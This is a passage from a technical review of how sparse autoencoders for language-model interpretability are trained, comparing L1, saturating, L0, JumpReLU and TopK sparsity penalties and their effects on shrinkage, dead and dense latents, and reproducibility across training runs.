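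The shape of the penalty explains only part of the improvement. When Farrell used the saturating penalty without the penalty on rare latents, half or more of the latents died and the error rose several-fold, to about the level of an SAE trained with L1 alone. When he combined L1 with the penalty on rare latents, the error was similar to that of the new SAEs, but L0 was about twice as high. Keeping latents alive thus accounts for much of the lower error, and the saturating shape accounts for the lower L0. These follow-up runs are the closest this group of experiments comes to an ablation, but they are informal and don't cover a full frontier. There was also only one L1 reference, so it is unclear what L1 would have achieved at other sparsity levels. Farrell also removed a bias that the reference subtracts from its input, after checking that this change alone did little to improve the L1 version.

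Dense latents appeared here too, but only a few. The SAE with λ = 0.00007 had seven latents that fired on more than 20% of tokens, and the reference had none. A quick inspection suggested that they were reasonably interpretable. One fired on the first few positions of a text, another on position 127 (the last in each context), and others on short prepositions or just after line breaks. The same or very similar latents appeared in all five SAEs, which is some evidence that they reflect the model rather than an accident of one training run.

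Farrell also tried tanh(f). It worked reasonably well, though not as well as the fraction on L0 and error, and it produced no dense latents, whereas Anthropic had been unable to get rid of them. The two teams used different models and activations, and the scale of the activations may also matter. With B = 1, the tanh has a slope of 0.79 at f = 0.5, so if most activations were below that, Farrell's version behaved much like L1 and would have shared its shrinkage and lack of dense latents.

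### Sigmoid and log penalties

A sigmoid is an S-shaped function that is flat at both ends. A series of experiments on OthelloGPT, a language model trained on Othello games, used one as a smoothed count of active latents. The penalty on a latent with activation f is 0.01 at f = 0 and 0.99 at f = δ, and it rises fastest halfway between. The best SAE had δ = 10, which gives a penalty of only 0.025 at f = 1. In the one-latent problem, such a penalty barely shrinks weak activations and shrinks those around 5 the most, which is the opposite of what an L1 replacement should do.

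The sigmoid penalty nevertheless succeeded by the measure used in the experiments, which was the number of latents that identify the state of a board square well. All the SAEs were trained on 100,000 games to reconstruct the residual stream after layer 3. A latent qualified if its activation separated positions with a given state from those without it with an AUROC above 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). There were 180 possible combinations of square and state. The sigmoid SAE had 38 such latents, compared with 29 for an L1 SAE and one for an SAE without a sparsity penalty.

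This advantage is not strong evidence. An earlier L1 run with the same coefficient had found 33, so about half of the gap could be variation between runs. The best sigmoid SAE was also barely sparse, with an average of 32.6% of its latents having activations above 1. The experimenter searched for good settings by intuition and scored only the SAEs that looked promising on sparsity and reconstruction. The experimenter regarded the results as a source of ideas for further study, not as a case for replacing L1.

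Several other methods went through the same test:

- The squared L1/L2 ratio found 21, fewer than L1.
- A penalty on everything outside the k largest activations found 28.
- A TopK activation function found 34.
- A "leaky" TopK, which shrinks the remaining activations to a small value instead of zero, found 45, the highest score of all.

So the best results came from changing the activation function and not the penalty.

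Log penalties are older than any of these. *Representation Learning*, a 2012 review of the field, traces the Student-t penalty log(1 + f²) to work on sparse coding by Olshausen and Field in 1996 and describes it as closely related to L1. The penalty has no ceiling, but its slope falls toward zero at large f. The slope is also zero at f = 0, so the penalty produces no exact zeros. In the one-latent problem with λ = 0.4, a coefficient of 0.15 shrinks to 0.11 rather than to zero, and a coefficient of 1 still shrinks to 0.80, the same as under L1. Using log(1 + f/ε) instead gives a positive slope at zero, which sets small enough coefficients exactly to zero. Apart from the log-based penalty in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, there is little evidence on how log penalties perform in SAEs, and the choice between a slowly fading slope and a true ceiling remains largely untested on language models.

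## Direct L0 objectives

Saturating penalties approximate a count of the active latents. A direct L0 objective uses the count itself, so every active latent costs λ, however strong its activation. In the one-latent problem, the penalty no longer depends on f once the latent is active. The best activation is then f = a, with a loss of λ. Switching the latent off gives a loss of a², so the latent is worth keeping only if a² exceeds λ:

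f = a if a > √λ, otherwise f = 0

With an L0 penalty of λ = 0.4, coefficients below about 0.632 become zero. A true coefficient of 0.6 is therefore lost, while coefficients of 0.7, 1 and 3 are unchanged. Removing noise of up to 0.5 with L0 requires λ = 0.25 and leaves coefficients of 1 and 3 unchanged, whereas removing it with L1 reduces both by 0.5.

A JumpReLU encoder, unlike a ReLU encoder, can reproduce this solution exactly, with a threshold θ of √λ.

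A whole SAE trained with a direct L0 objective also has no shrinkage, by the same scaling argument as for p-annealing. Rescaling all activations leaves L0 unchanged, so the relative reconstruction bias γ is exactly one once training has converged.

### A gradient for the threshold

Learning θ remains difficult. On a single input, a slight change in θ usually changes neither the number of active latents nor the reconstruction, so neither term of the loss provides a gradient for θ.

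Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this in the JumpReLU paper by considering the expected loss, the average over all possible inputs. Pre-activations vary continuously from input to input, so a small increase in the threshold θ switches the latent off on slightly more inputs, and the expected loss changes smoothly.

Suppose that 2% of inputs have a coefficient between 0.5 and 0.6, spread evenly, and that λ = 0.4. Raising θ from 0.50 to 0.51 switches the latent off on 0.2% of inputs. On each of these, the squared error rises by about 0.25 and the penalty falls by 0.4, so the expected loss falls by about 0.0003. Raising θ continues to lower the expected loss until the added error equals λ, at the same cut-off as before, θ² = 0.4.

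The general formula for one latent is

∂E[loss]/∂θ = (R − λ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold, or how often they fall near it. R is the average increase in squared reconstruction error from switching the latent off on inputs where its pre-activation equals θ. If R is greater than λ, keeping the latent on at that strength reduces the total loss, so gradient descent lowers the threshold. If R is smaller, the threshold rises.

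In terms of quantities available during training, R is the average of

2θ d · (x − x̂)

where d is the latent's decoder vector and x̂ counts the latent as half active at its threshold. In the one-latent problem, a half-active latent leaves θ/2 unexplained, so the expression equals 2θ × θ/2 = θ², as it should.

Under this formula, thresholds also depend on noise. Suppose that when a latent's pre-activation is 0.7, its concept is present with strength 0.7 on half of the inputs and absent on the other half. Switching the latent off raises the squared error by 0.49 in the first case and lowers it by 0.49 in the second. These changes cancel, so R is zero and the threshold rises until the latent's activations are more reliable. Latents can therefore have different thresholds even though they share the same λ.

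### Estimating the gradient from a batch

A batch almost never contains a pre-activation exactly equal to θ, so the method uses a window of width ε centred on θ. For a batch of N inputs, the estimate is

(1 / (Nε)) × Σ (2θ d · (x − x̂) − λ)

where the sum covers only the inputs whose pre-activation lies within ε/2 of θ. This is kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a density at one point by counting the observations near it.

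In code, the method is a straight-through estimator. The forward pass keeps the actual jump at θ. Inside the window, the backward pass sets the derivative with respect to θ to −1/ε for the latent count and −θ/ε for the latent's activation. Outside the window, it sets both to zero. With these substitutes, ordinary backpropagation produces exactly the sum above, so the resulting gradient is justified as an estimate of the true gradient of the expected loss.

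The choice of ε involves a tradeoff between noise and bias. A narrow window gives noisy estimates because few inputs fall inside it. If pre-activations near θ are as common as in the example above, a batch of 4,096 inputs has about 82 in a window of width 0.1, but on average fewer than one in a window of width 0.001. A wide window gives biased estimates because it includes inputs on which switching the latent off has a different effect than at the threshold. With evenly spread coefficients and λ = 0.4, the threshold in the one-latent problem settles at about 0.645 for ε = 0.1 and 0.77 for ε = 1, instead of 0.632.

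Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the activation vectors to a mean squared length of one, tested a range of values for ε, and chose 0.001. This window is so narrow that hardly any activations in a batch of 4,096 fall inside it, even for the most frequent latents, as the team explained in the discussion under the paper's LessWrong announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*. Training worked anyway, probably because each update moves the threshold only slightly and the noise averages out over many steps. Larger batches and momentum, which should both reduce noise, did not help much. Triangular and Gaussian windows gave similar results to the rectangular one.

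The team suspected that a single width ε is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others. A separate width for each latent might work better, but it would need a reliable way to adjust the widths during training.

### Which parameters the penalty trains

In this method, the L0 term trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights receive gradients only from the reconstruction error, so they learn to minimize that error using whichever latents are active. An L1 penalty, by contrast, also contributes gradients to the encoder weights of every active latent.

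Using the estimated gradient to train only the thresholds has a possible drawback. The same threshold applies to every input, so if a latent is useful on some inputs near its threshold and harmful on others, moving the threshold can't separate them, but changing the encoder weights might. This is a reason to pass the estimated gradient to the other parameters too, as Anthropic did in its January 2025 recipe. However, the JumpReLU team had tried substitute gradients for the other parameters and, according to the LessWrong discussion, found that they worked less well than training the thresholds alone.

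The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the recipes differ in other ways. Anthropic uses ε = 2 on activation vectors with an average length of √n. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, this window is about 30 times as wide relative to the inputs as the one in the JumpReLU paper. At the initial threshold of about 1.1, it covers pre-activations from 0.1 to 2.1. Many more inputs therefore contribute to each gradient estimate, which reduces noise but increases bias. Unlike an L0 count, Anthropic's tanh penalty also has a slope for weakly active latents, which acts directly on their encoder weights and decoder norms. No published experiment changes only which parameters receive the estimated gradient.

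### Aiming at a chosen L0

To reach a particular L0 without repeated training runs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a penalty that aims at a target:

λ (L0 / L0_target − 1)²

where L0 is the number of active latents on the input. With λ = 1 and a target of 100, an additional latent costs about 0.01 on an input with 150 active latents and nothing on an input with 100. On an input with 50, it lowers the penalty by about 0.01. Reconstruction usually favours more latents, so L0 should settle slightly above the target. If the least useful active latent reduces the squared error by 0.001, for instance, the balance lies at about 105. A larger λ would bring L0 closer to the target.

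The team tested this loss with λ = 1 on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs ended close to their target L0 values, and their sparsity-fidelity frontier was similar to the one for the plain L0 penalty. The loss penalizes each latent more on inputs that use many latents than on inputs that use few, which discourages L0 from varying between inputs. This could have hurt reconstruction, but the effect was small, at least at this layer.

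Targeted penalties have since become common in public collections of SAEs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders on every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. They kept ε at 0.001 and used the penalty

λ (2 / L0_target) (L0 − L0_target)²

According to the paper, the factor in front makes the gradient roughly match that of the plain L0 penalty when L0 is twice the target. Under the printed formula, however, one more latent adds 4λ to the loss at that point, and the two gradients match when L0 is 25% above the target. This discrepancy matters when reusing a value of λ from a plain L0 penalty.

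*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* groups the released models by target L0 into small (10–20), medium (30–60) and big (90–150). A target is also easy to change during training. McDougall and colleagues built their multi-layer models from trained single-layer SAEs, which together had too many active latents. They set a high initial target to match that number, then lowered it to the desired value over 50,000 steps.

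He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model, with L0 targets of 80 and 160. They preferred JumpReLU to TopK partly because it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. Doubling the target had little effect on the share of variance explained, but generally helped preserve the language model's performance.

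### TopK as a constraint

TopK replaces the sparsity penalty with a constraint that allows at most k active latents per input. Like the L0 penalty, it does not shrink the activations it keeps.

The two approaches differ when inputs need different numbers of latents. Suppose the decoder vectors are orthogonal and two inputs have these true coefficients:

| Input | True coefficients | Kept by TopK (k = 2) | Kept by L0 penalty (λ = 0.4) |
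|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0.5, 0.2 | 3, 0.5 | 3 |
| B | 2, 1.5, 1 | 2, 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1 |
| Total squared error | | 1.04 | 0.29 |

Both methods use four latents in total, but TopK keeps a coefficient of 0.5 in input A and discards a coefficient of 1 in input B. An L0 penalty would need a λ between 0.04 and 0.25 for input A and between 1 and 2.25 for input B to give the same result as TopK. *Priors in Time* (2025) likewise describes each input in a TopK SAE as having its own Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per latent that makes the constraint hold, whereas all inputs in a BatchTopK batch share one.

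In the example, BatchTopK would keep the four largest coefficients across both inputs, the same ones as the L0 penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that this flexibility improves reconstruction over TopK at the same average L0. During training, whether a latent is active on an input depends on the other inputs in the batch. The trained SAE therefore switches to a JumpReLU with a single threshold for all latents, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs, estimates this threshold from the selections during training.

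A trained BatchTopK SAE computes nearly the same function as a JumpReLU SAE, but its shared threshold is determined by k and receives no gradient.

### The frontier on Gemma 2 9B

The main test of the L0 penalty comes from the Gemma 2 9B experiments that also compared the two versions of the Gated loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured how much the language model's prediction loss rose when reconstructions replaced its activations. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently did better than Gated SAEs, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs, on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. The paper plots these results without stating the size of the gaps, and describes JumpReLU as a mild improvement. JumpReLU SAEs also require less computation than either alternative, because they have no auxiliary loss and do not have to sort latents by activation.

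The Gated SAEs in these experiments shared weights between their two encoder steps, which makes them mathematically equivalent to JumpReLU SAEs. Any difference between the two frontiers must therefore come from training, where the Gated SAEs used an L1 penalty and an auxiliary term instead of the L0 penalty.

The team gave further informal evidence for this in the LessWrong discussion, reporting that replacing L0 with L1 in a JumpReLU SAE worsened the frontier, leaving it not significantly better than that of Gated SAEs. They were replying from memory and gave no figures, but this is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two penalties with the same activation function.

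Training a threshold does not by itself guarantee a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. ProLU, an earlier method, trains a similar threshold with a different straight-through estimator. Gao and colleagues found that ProLU reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK at the same L0, while Gated SAEs were comparable to TopK.

The Gemma results cover three layers of one model, though preliminary JumpReLU experiments on Pythia models gave very similar results. The gain in fidelity did not make latents less interpretable on average, but JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did.

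### The effect of a wrong L0

Direct control over L0 makes it more important to know which value to choose. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there is a correct value and that SAEs learn the wrong directions when L0 is too far from it. Comparisons along the sparsity-fidelity frontier, by contrast, leave the choice of L0 to preference.

The first experiments used synthetic data in which the true concept directions were known. The smallest case had five orthogonal directions, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. Another SAE was initialized at the correct solution but trained with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four concepts moved away from their correct directions and gained a positive component of the first concept's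 direction. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component instead. Similarly, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together.

Mixing concepts in one latent improves reconstruction because an active latent can then substitute for one that the L0 limit keeps inactive. The paper's proof includes an example with two concepts, A and B, each of strength 1, and only one active latent per input. The table compares a latent that represents only A with one that points along 0.6 A + 0.4 B, scaled to unit length.

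| Concepts present | Share of inputs | Error with latent for A | Error with mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The mixed latent has a larger error whenever A occurs alone, but its average error is less than half as large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the argument to any number of orthogonal concepts in a TopK SAE whose encoder and decoder share their weights. If some inputs contain more than k concepts, the correct solution is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so gradient descent moves away from it.

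In a larger test with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the correct directions, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. The wrong SAE would therefore look better on a plot of sparsity against fidelity. Training with an L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents but left many others correct, whereas training with an L0 of 5 damaged every latent.

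A low L0 can do lasting damage. When the team started training with an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong, but starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 worked well. Raising λ gradually from zero has the advantage that L0 approaches its final value from above.

On the synthetic data, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's recipe were less sensitive to the choice of λ, and a wide range of values gave an L0 close to 11. A possible reason is that when a latent's pre-activations are either close to zero or well above it, p(θ) is small in between, so the gradient barely moves the threshold. Language model activations may not have such clear gaps.

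For language models, nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of it. They computed the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder vectors, because latents that absorb the same concepts point in more similar directions. On the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. They also measured sparse probing, in which a simple classifier must detect a concept from only a few latents.

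In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, sparse probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where decoder similarity began to rise sharply. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the team estimated a correct L0 of 200 to 250, but most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. *Gemma Scope 2* also uses lower targets, from 10 to 150, although for different models.

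The estimate is rough because decoder similarity sometimes has a broad, flat minimum. It is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one. The right L0 also depends on the size of the SAE. With only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic concepts, it fell from 11 to about 7.6. The best value can vary with the measure of quality too. In experiments on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that single latents matched known concepts best at an intermediate k, but simple text patterns explained the latents less well as k increased.

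The choice of training method matters more when L0 is too high. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly in sparse probing at low L0, but JumpReLU was much better at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at high L0, BatchTopK's single threshold is too low for some latents and still too high for others, while JumpReLU can adjust each latent's threshold separately. Their JumpReLU SAEs also used Anthropic's tanh penalty and passed gradients to all parameters, so the separate thresholds may not be the only cause of the difference.

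## Dead latents, dense latents and training stability

The one-latent problem assumes that the latent already points in a useful direction. Most latents do not at the start of training, and a penalty can permanently deactivate one before it has learned to represent anything. The penalty also affects how often the remaining latents fire and whether a second training run would produce the same ones.

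### How latents die

Take a ReLU latent with an L1 penalty and a decoder vector d of length one. On an input where the latent is active, the gradient of the loss with respect to its encoder bias is

λ − 2 d · (x − x̂)

The second term measures how much of the remaining reconstruction error lies along d. If that error averages less than λ/2 over the inputs on which the latent fires, gradient descent lowers the bias. With λ = 0.4, an average error of 1 along d gives a gradient of −1.6, so the bias rises and the latent fires more. A latent with a random direction might have an average error of only 0.05, which gives a gradient of +0.3, so the bias falls and the latent fires on fewer inputs.

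While the latent still fires, the reconstruction error also turns its weights towards a more useful direction. The latent stays alive if this happens before its bias falls too far. Once its pre-activation is negative on every input, the ReLU passes no gradient to the encoder, and the decoder vector gets none either because its gradient is proportional to the activation. Only a shift in the shared decoder bias, which the encoder subtracts from the input, could then bring the latent back.

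An L0 penalty that trains only the thresholds does not affect the encoder weights in this way. But a JumpReLU latent can still die if its threshold rises above all its pre-activations. Its encoder and decoder weights then get no gradient, and its threshold gets one only from pre-activations within ε/2 of it.

Dead latents waste memory and computation. With p-annealing alone, about 73% of the 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M stayed alive. The share can be lower in large SAEs. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, about 12 million of the 34 million latents in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive.

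### Keeping latents alive

Raising λ slowly gives latents time to learn useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength. In the example above, the bias of the badly placed latent starts to fall only when λ exceeds 0.1. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, which left under 1% of latents dead, raises λ over the first 5% of training. *SynthSAEBench* raises it over the first third for its L1 SAEs, and Anthropic's January 2025 recipe raises it over the whole run. These recipes differ in too many other ways to show which length works best.

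Warming up the sparsity coefficient seems to matter less when the penalty doesn't act on the encoder weights. *SynthSAEBench* trains its JumpReLU SAEs without a warm-up, adjusting the coefficient from the first step to reach a target L0, and still reports few dead latents. However, it uses synthetic data and tunes several settings to suit that data.

The January 2025 recipe also initialises every latent to fire on some inputs. Anthropic runs a sample of the data through the untrained encoder and sets each bias so that the latent fires on 10,000/m of the inputs, where m is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents then fire on each input, compared with perhaps 100 in a finished SAE. With 131,072 latents, each one fires on 7.6% of inputs, or about 2,500 times in a batch of 32,768, so every latent gets a gradient from the first step. Anthropic considers this initialisation important for avoiding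 dead latents. It also suits a λ that starts at zero, since a strong penalty would push down all 10,000 active latents at once.

For latents that die anyway, the recipe adds a pre-activation loss:

L_P = λ_P Σ ReLU(θ_i − z_i) ‖d_i‖

Here z_i is the latent's pre-activation, θ_i its threshold and d_i its decoder vector. The term is zero when the latent fires and otherwise grows with the distance between the pre-activation and the threshold, so gradient descent raises the pre-activation and lowers the threshold. Anthropic found the loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. Anthropic's published formula uses the activation f_i instead of z_i, but f_i is zero for every inactive latent, so that version would give the encoder almost no gradient. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reuse the loss and define it on the pre-activation, which also fits the loss's name.

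Most latents are off on most inputs, so the pre-activation loss applies to them almost all the time and its coefficient λ_P has to be tiny (Anthropic uses 3 × 10⁻⁶). Suppose the reconstruction error gives a latent's bias a gradient of about 1 whenever the latent fires. If the latent fires on one input in 1,000, the average reconstruction gradient is about 0.001, over 300 times that of the pre-activation loss. If it fires on one in a million, the pre-activation loss has about three times the gradient of the reconstruction error. The pre-activation loss therefore barely affects healthy latents but outweighs the reconstruction error for those that are dead or nearly dead.

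The pre-activation loss raises a dead latent's pre-activation on all inputs alike, so it restores the gradient but doesn't give the latent a useful direction. TopK SAEs usually rely on an auxiliary loss that does both by training the dead latents closest to firing to reconstruct what the live latents missed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 512 dead latents at a time in this loss on Gemma 2 9B. This kind of extra gradient signal may be especially valuable early in training. Conerly and colleagues found that the training loss improved when a bug in Anthropic's ghost grads treated every latent as dead for the first steps.

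In the Gemma 2 9B experiments, the JumpReLU SAEs and the TopK SAEs with this auxiliary loss had few dead latents (latents that fire on fewer than one in 10 million tokens), and neither needed resampling. Other comparisons of Gated and TopK SAEs disagree about dead latents, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that these comparisons also used different remedies for them. The number of dead latents therefore depends on the remedy as well as the penalty.

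The original JumpReLU method can have the opposite problem, with latents switching off too slowly. A practitioner's post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, describes runs in which, for about the first billion tokens, L0 hardly fell and a larger λ seemed to have no effect. A successful run took around 2 billion tokens. The narrow window around each threshold is a likely cause. If pre-activations fall inside a latent's window in only one batch out of 100, the threshold moves at about a tenth of the speed that a steady gradient would give, because Adam divides the average gradient by its root mean square. Anthropic's much wider window should largely avoid this delay.

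### Which penalties produce dense latents

Anthropic's tanh SAEs of February 2024 had many more dense latents than its L1 SAEs, and several other methods that reduce shrinkage show a similar pattern. A possible reason is that these methods, like the tanh penalty, penalize strong, frequent latents less relative to other latents than L1 does. For example, if one latent fires on half of all tokens with an activation of 10, and another fires on one token in 1,000 with an activation of 1, the first latent's average penalty is 5,000 times the second's under L1 but only 500 times under L0.

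This remains a conjecture. It would explain dense latents that carry large contributions, and Anthropic notes that the densest latents have an above-average effect on reconstruction. But it doesn't predict how many dense latents an SAE will learn, because that also depends on how much they reduce the error.

Anthropic's comparison of June 2024 gives counts for four SAEs:

| SAE | L0 | Latents firing on over 1% of tokens | Latents firing on over 0.1% of tokens |
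|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

TopK had more dense latents than L1 at both cut-offs, even with k = 20, where only about half as many latents were active per token. Gated had about 14 times as many as L1 at the lower cut-off but slightly fewer above 1%. Most of the latents active on an average token in the L1 SAE were rare. Even if its 13 densest latents fired on every token, at least 21 of the 38 active on an average token would have to be latents that fired on less than 0.1% of tokens. The comparison covers only one SAE per row, and Anthropic spent less effort tuning the TopK and Gated SAEs than the L1 SAE.

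On Gemma 2 9B, the cut-off for calling a latent dense also affects which method has more of them. Latents that fired on over 10% of tokens were consistently more common in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in Gated SAEs, except in very sparse SAEs, where there were almost none. With a cut-off of 1%, Gated SAEs had about as many dense latents as JumpReLU SAEs, but considerably more at higher L0.

Latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens always made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 79 out of about 131,000. This share understates their role, since in SAEs with an L0 below 100, 79 such latents would account for about eight or more of the latents active on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found them less interpretable than other latents, although they became more interpretable in sparser SAEs.

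The Gated results suggest that removing shrinkage from the reconstruction does not by itself produce very dense latents. The L1 penalty on a Gated SAE's gate is still large for a latent whose gate is strongly active on many tokens. In the LessWrong discussion of their paper, the JumpReLU team guessed that replacing L0 with L1 would remove the dense latents from JumpReLU SAEs too, but had not checked.

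The team also suggested that dense latents might account for some of JumpReLU's better reconstruction. Gated SAEs might already be close to the best frontier an SAE can reach without dense latents. If so, a penalty that removed these latents could push JumpReLU back to the Gated frontier.

### Defect or signal

Whether that would be a loss depends on what dense latents represent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of them reflect real signals present on a large share of tokens. Researchers had often treated dense latents as noise because their activations fit no obvious concept.

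The main experiment used TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues identified the subspace spanned by the dense latents, those that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They removed this subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result held for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If the training objective produced dense latents from any data, the new SAE should have formed them from the directions that remained after the dense subspace was removed.

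Many dense latents also came in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. This pairing makes sense for a signal that can be positive or negative, such as a position relative to the middle of a sentence. A latent's activation can't go below zero, so an SAE needs one latent for the positive values and another for the negative values. Together, the two may fire on most tokens.

Sun and colleagues then looked for the functions of dense latents in JumpReLU SAEs on the same model. They found several kinds:

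- Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Some fire on nouns, verbs and other content words, mostly in early layers.
- Some seem to mark the current topic of a text, so their meaning changes from text to text.
- In the late layers, some promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. These made up 20% of the dense latents at layer 25.
- At the same layer, 40% of the dense latents have encoder vectors with an unusually large component in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. One pair of these latents closely followed how uncertain the model was, and removing it made the predictions more confident.

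In April 2025, Anthropic reached a similar view of its largest cross-layer transcoder, which it had trained with a tanh penalty. It inspected the ten densest of the 30 million latents and found plausible interpretations for six, many involving tokenisation or grammar. It was surprised to find interpretable dense latents, since a dictionary that large could have split each one into many rarer latents.

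These findings don't show that every dense latent is meaningful. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of theirs and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. Even where the dense latents span a meaningful subspace, the individual latents may describe it poorly. Sun's earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that the subspace of the dense latents was consistent across SAEs trained from different random seeds, but the individual latents were not.

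The retraining experiment is also compatible with the view that the penalty matters. It shows that dense latents appear only when the data contains a dense signal, but the SAE might represent that signal in different ways. The penalty helps determine whether the SAE uses a few dense latents, splits the signal among many sparse ones, or leaves some of it unexplained.

### Penalising firing frequency

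In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove dense latents directly. They started from the fact that the average L0 equals the sum of all latents' firing frequencies, so an L0 penalty doesn't depend on how those frequencies are distributed. For example, L0 is 10 whether an SAE has 1,000 latents that each fire on 1% of tokens, or ten that each fire on 50% and 990 that each fire on about 0.5%.

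They therefore added a term proportional to the squared firing frequencies. The combined penalty has the form

λ Σ p_i (1 + p_i/p₀)

where p_i is latent i's firing frequency in the batch and p₀ sets where the second term takes over. With p₀ = 0.1, the penalty on a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens rises by only 1%. At a frequency of 10% it doubles, and at 50% it is six times as large as under plain L0. The first SAE in the example now has a penalty of 11λ and the second one of about 35λ. JumpReLU makes such penalties easy to try, because the straight-through estimator can supply a gradient for the firing frequencies just as it does for L0.

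The team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated the dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the plain L0 penalty, but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs. At least on this layer, dense latents do not explain all of JumpReLU's advantage over Gated SAEs.

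Interpretability scores averaged equally over latents showed no clear pattern. When latents were weighted by how often they fire, so that a confusing dense latent counted for more than a confusing rare one, the new penalty tended to score better than the plain L0 penalty. Gated SAEs still seemed to have the best weighted scores at low L0.

An SAE can also lower a frequency penalty without its latents becoming more interpretable. If it splits a latent that fires on 50% of tokens into ten that each fire on a different 5%, L0 stays the same and reconstruction can too, but with p₀ = 0.1 the penalty falls from 3λ to 0.75λ. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may just break up uninterpretable latents in this way. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their post that describes the method, objected that this could move an SAE further from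 the model's real features even if interpretability scores improved. Sun and colleagues also question penalties that target dense latents, and suggest giving SAEs separate capacity for dense signals.

Despite these doubts, Google DeepMind trained all the models in its Gemma Scope 2 release with a frequency penalty. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this prevented high-frequency latents from forming. In these models, a signal such as sentence position is therefore likely to be spread over several latents or partly missing.

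### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE's latents correspond to something in the language model, a second SAE trained from a different random seed should learn most of the same latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the latents that matter most to the model are often the least likely to recur, and that an L1 penalty prevents this.

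They ranked latents by how much the language model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. A latent counted as shared if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in the other SAE. In five of the ten language models they tested, TopK SAEs shared only 5–11% of their 50 most important latents, compared with 47–63% of all latents.

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. Because of them, a single direction can account for over 90% of the variance in a model's activations. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction in many equally good ways. Suppose the activation has a component of length 10 along it:

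- One latent that points exactly along the direction needs an activation of 10.
- Two latents that point 60° to either side also need an activation of 10 each. Their sideways parts cancel, so the reconstruction is the same.

Under TopK, the two solutions score equally as long as both fit within the k latents, so the random seed can determine which one is learned. The L1 penalty is lower for the first, where the activations sum to 10 instead of 20. The second solution makes both latents look extremely important, because setting either one to zero halves the component along the main direction and leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which adds an error of 8.7 at right angles to that direction. In four of the models, removing only the sideways parts of the top 50 latents did 88–100% as much damage as removing those latents entirely.

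The table shows the average percentage of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another run. The second column gives the share of variance along the main direction.

| Model | Variance along main direction | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
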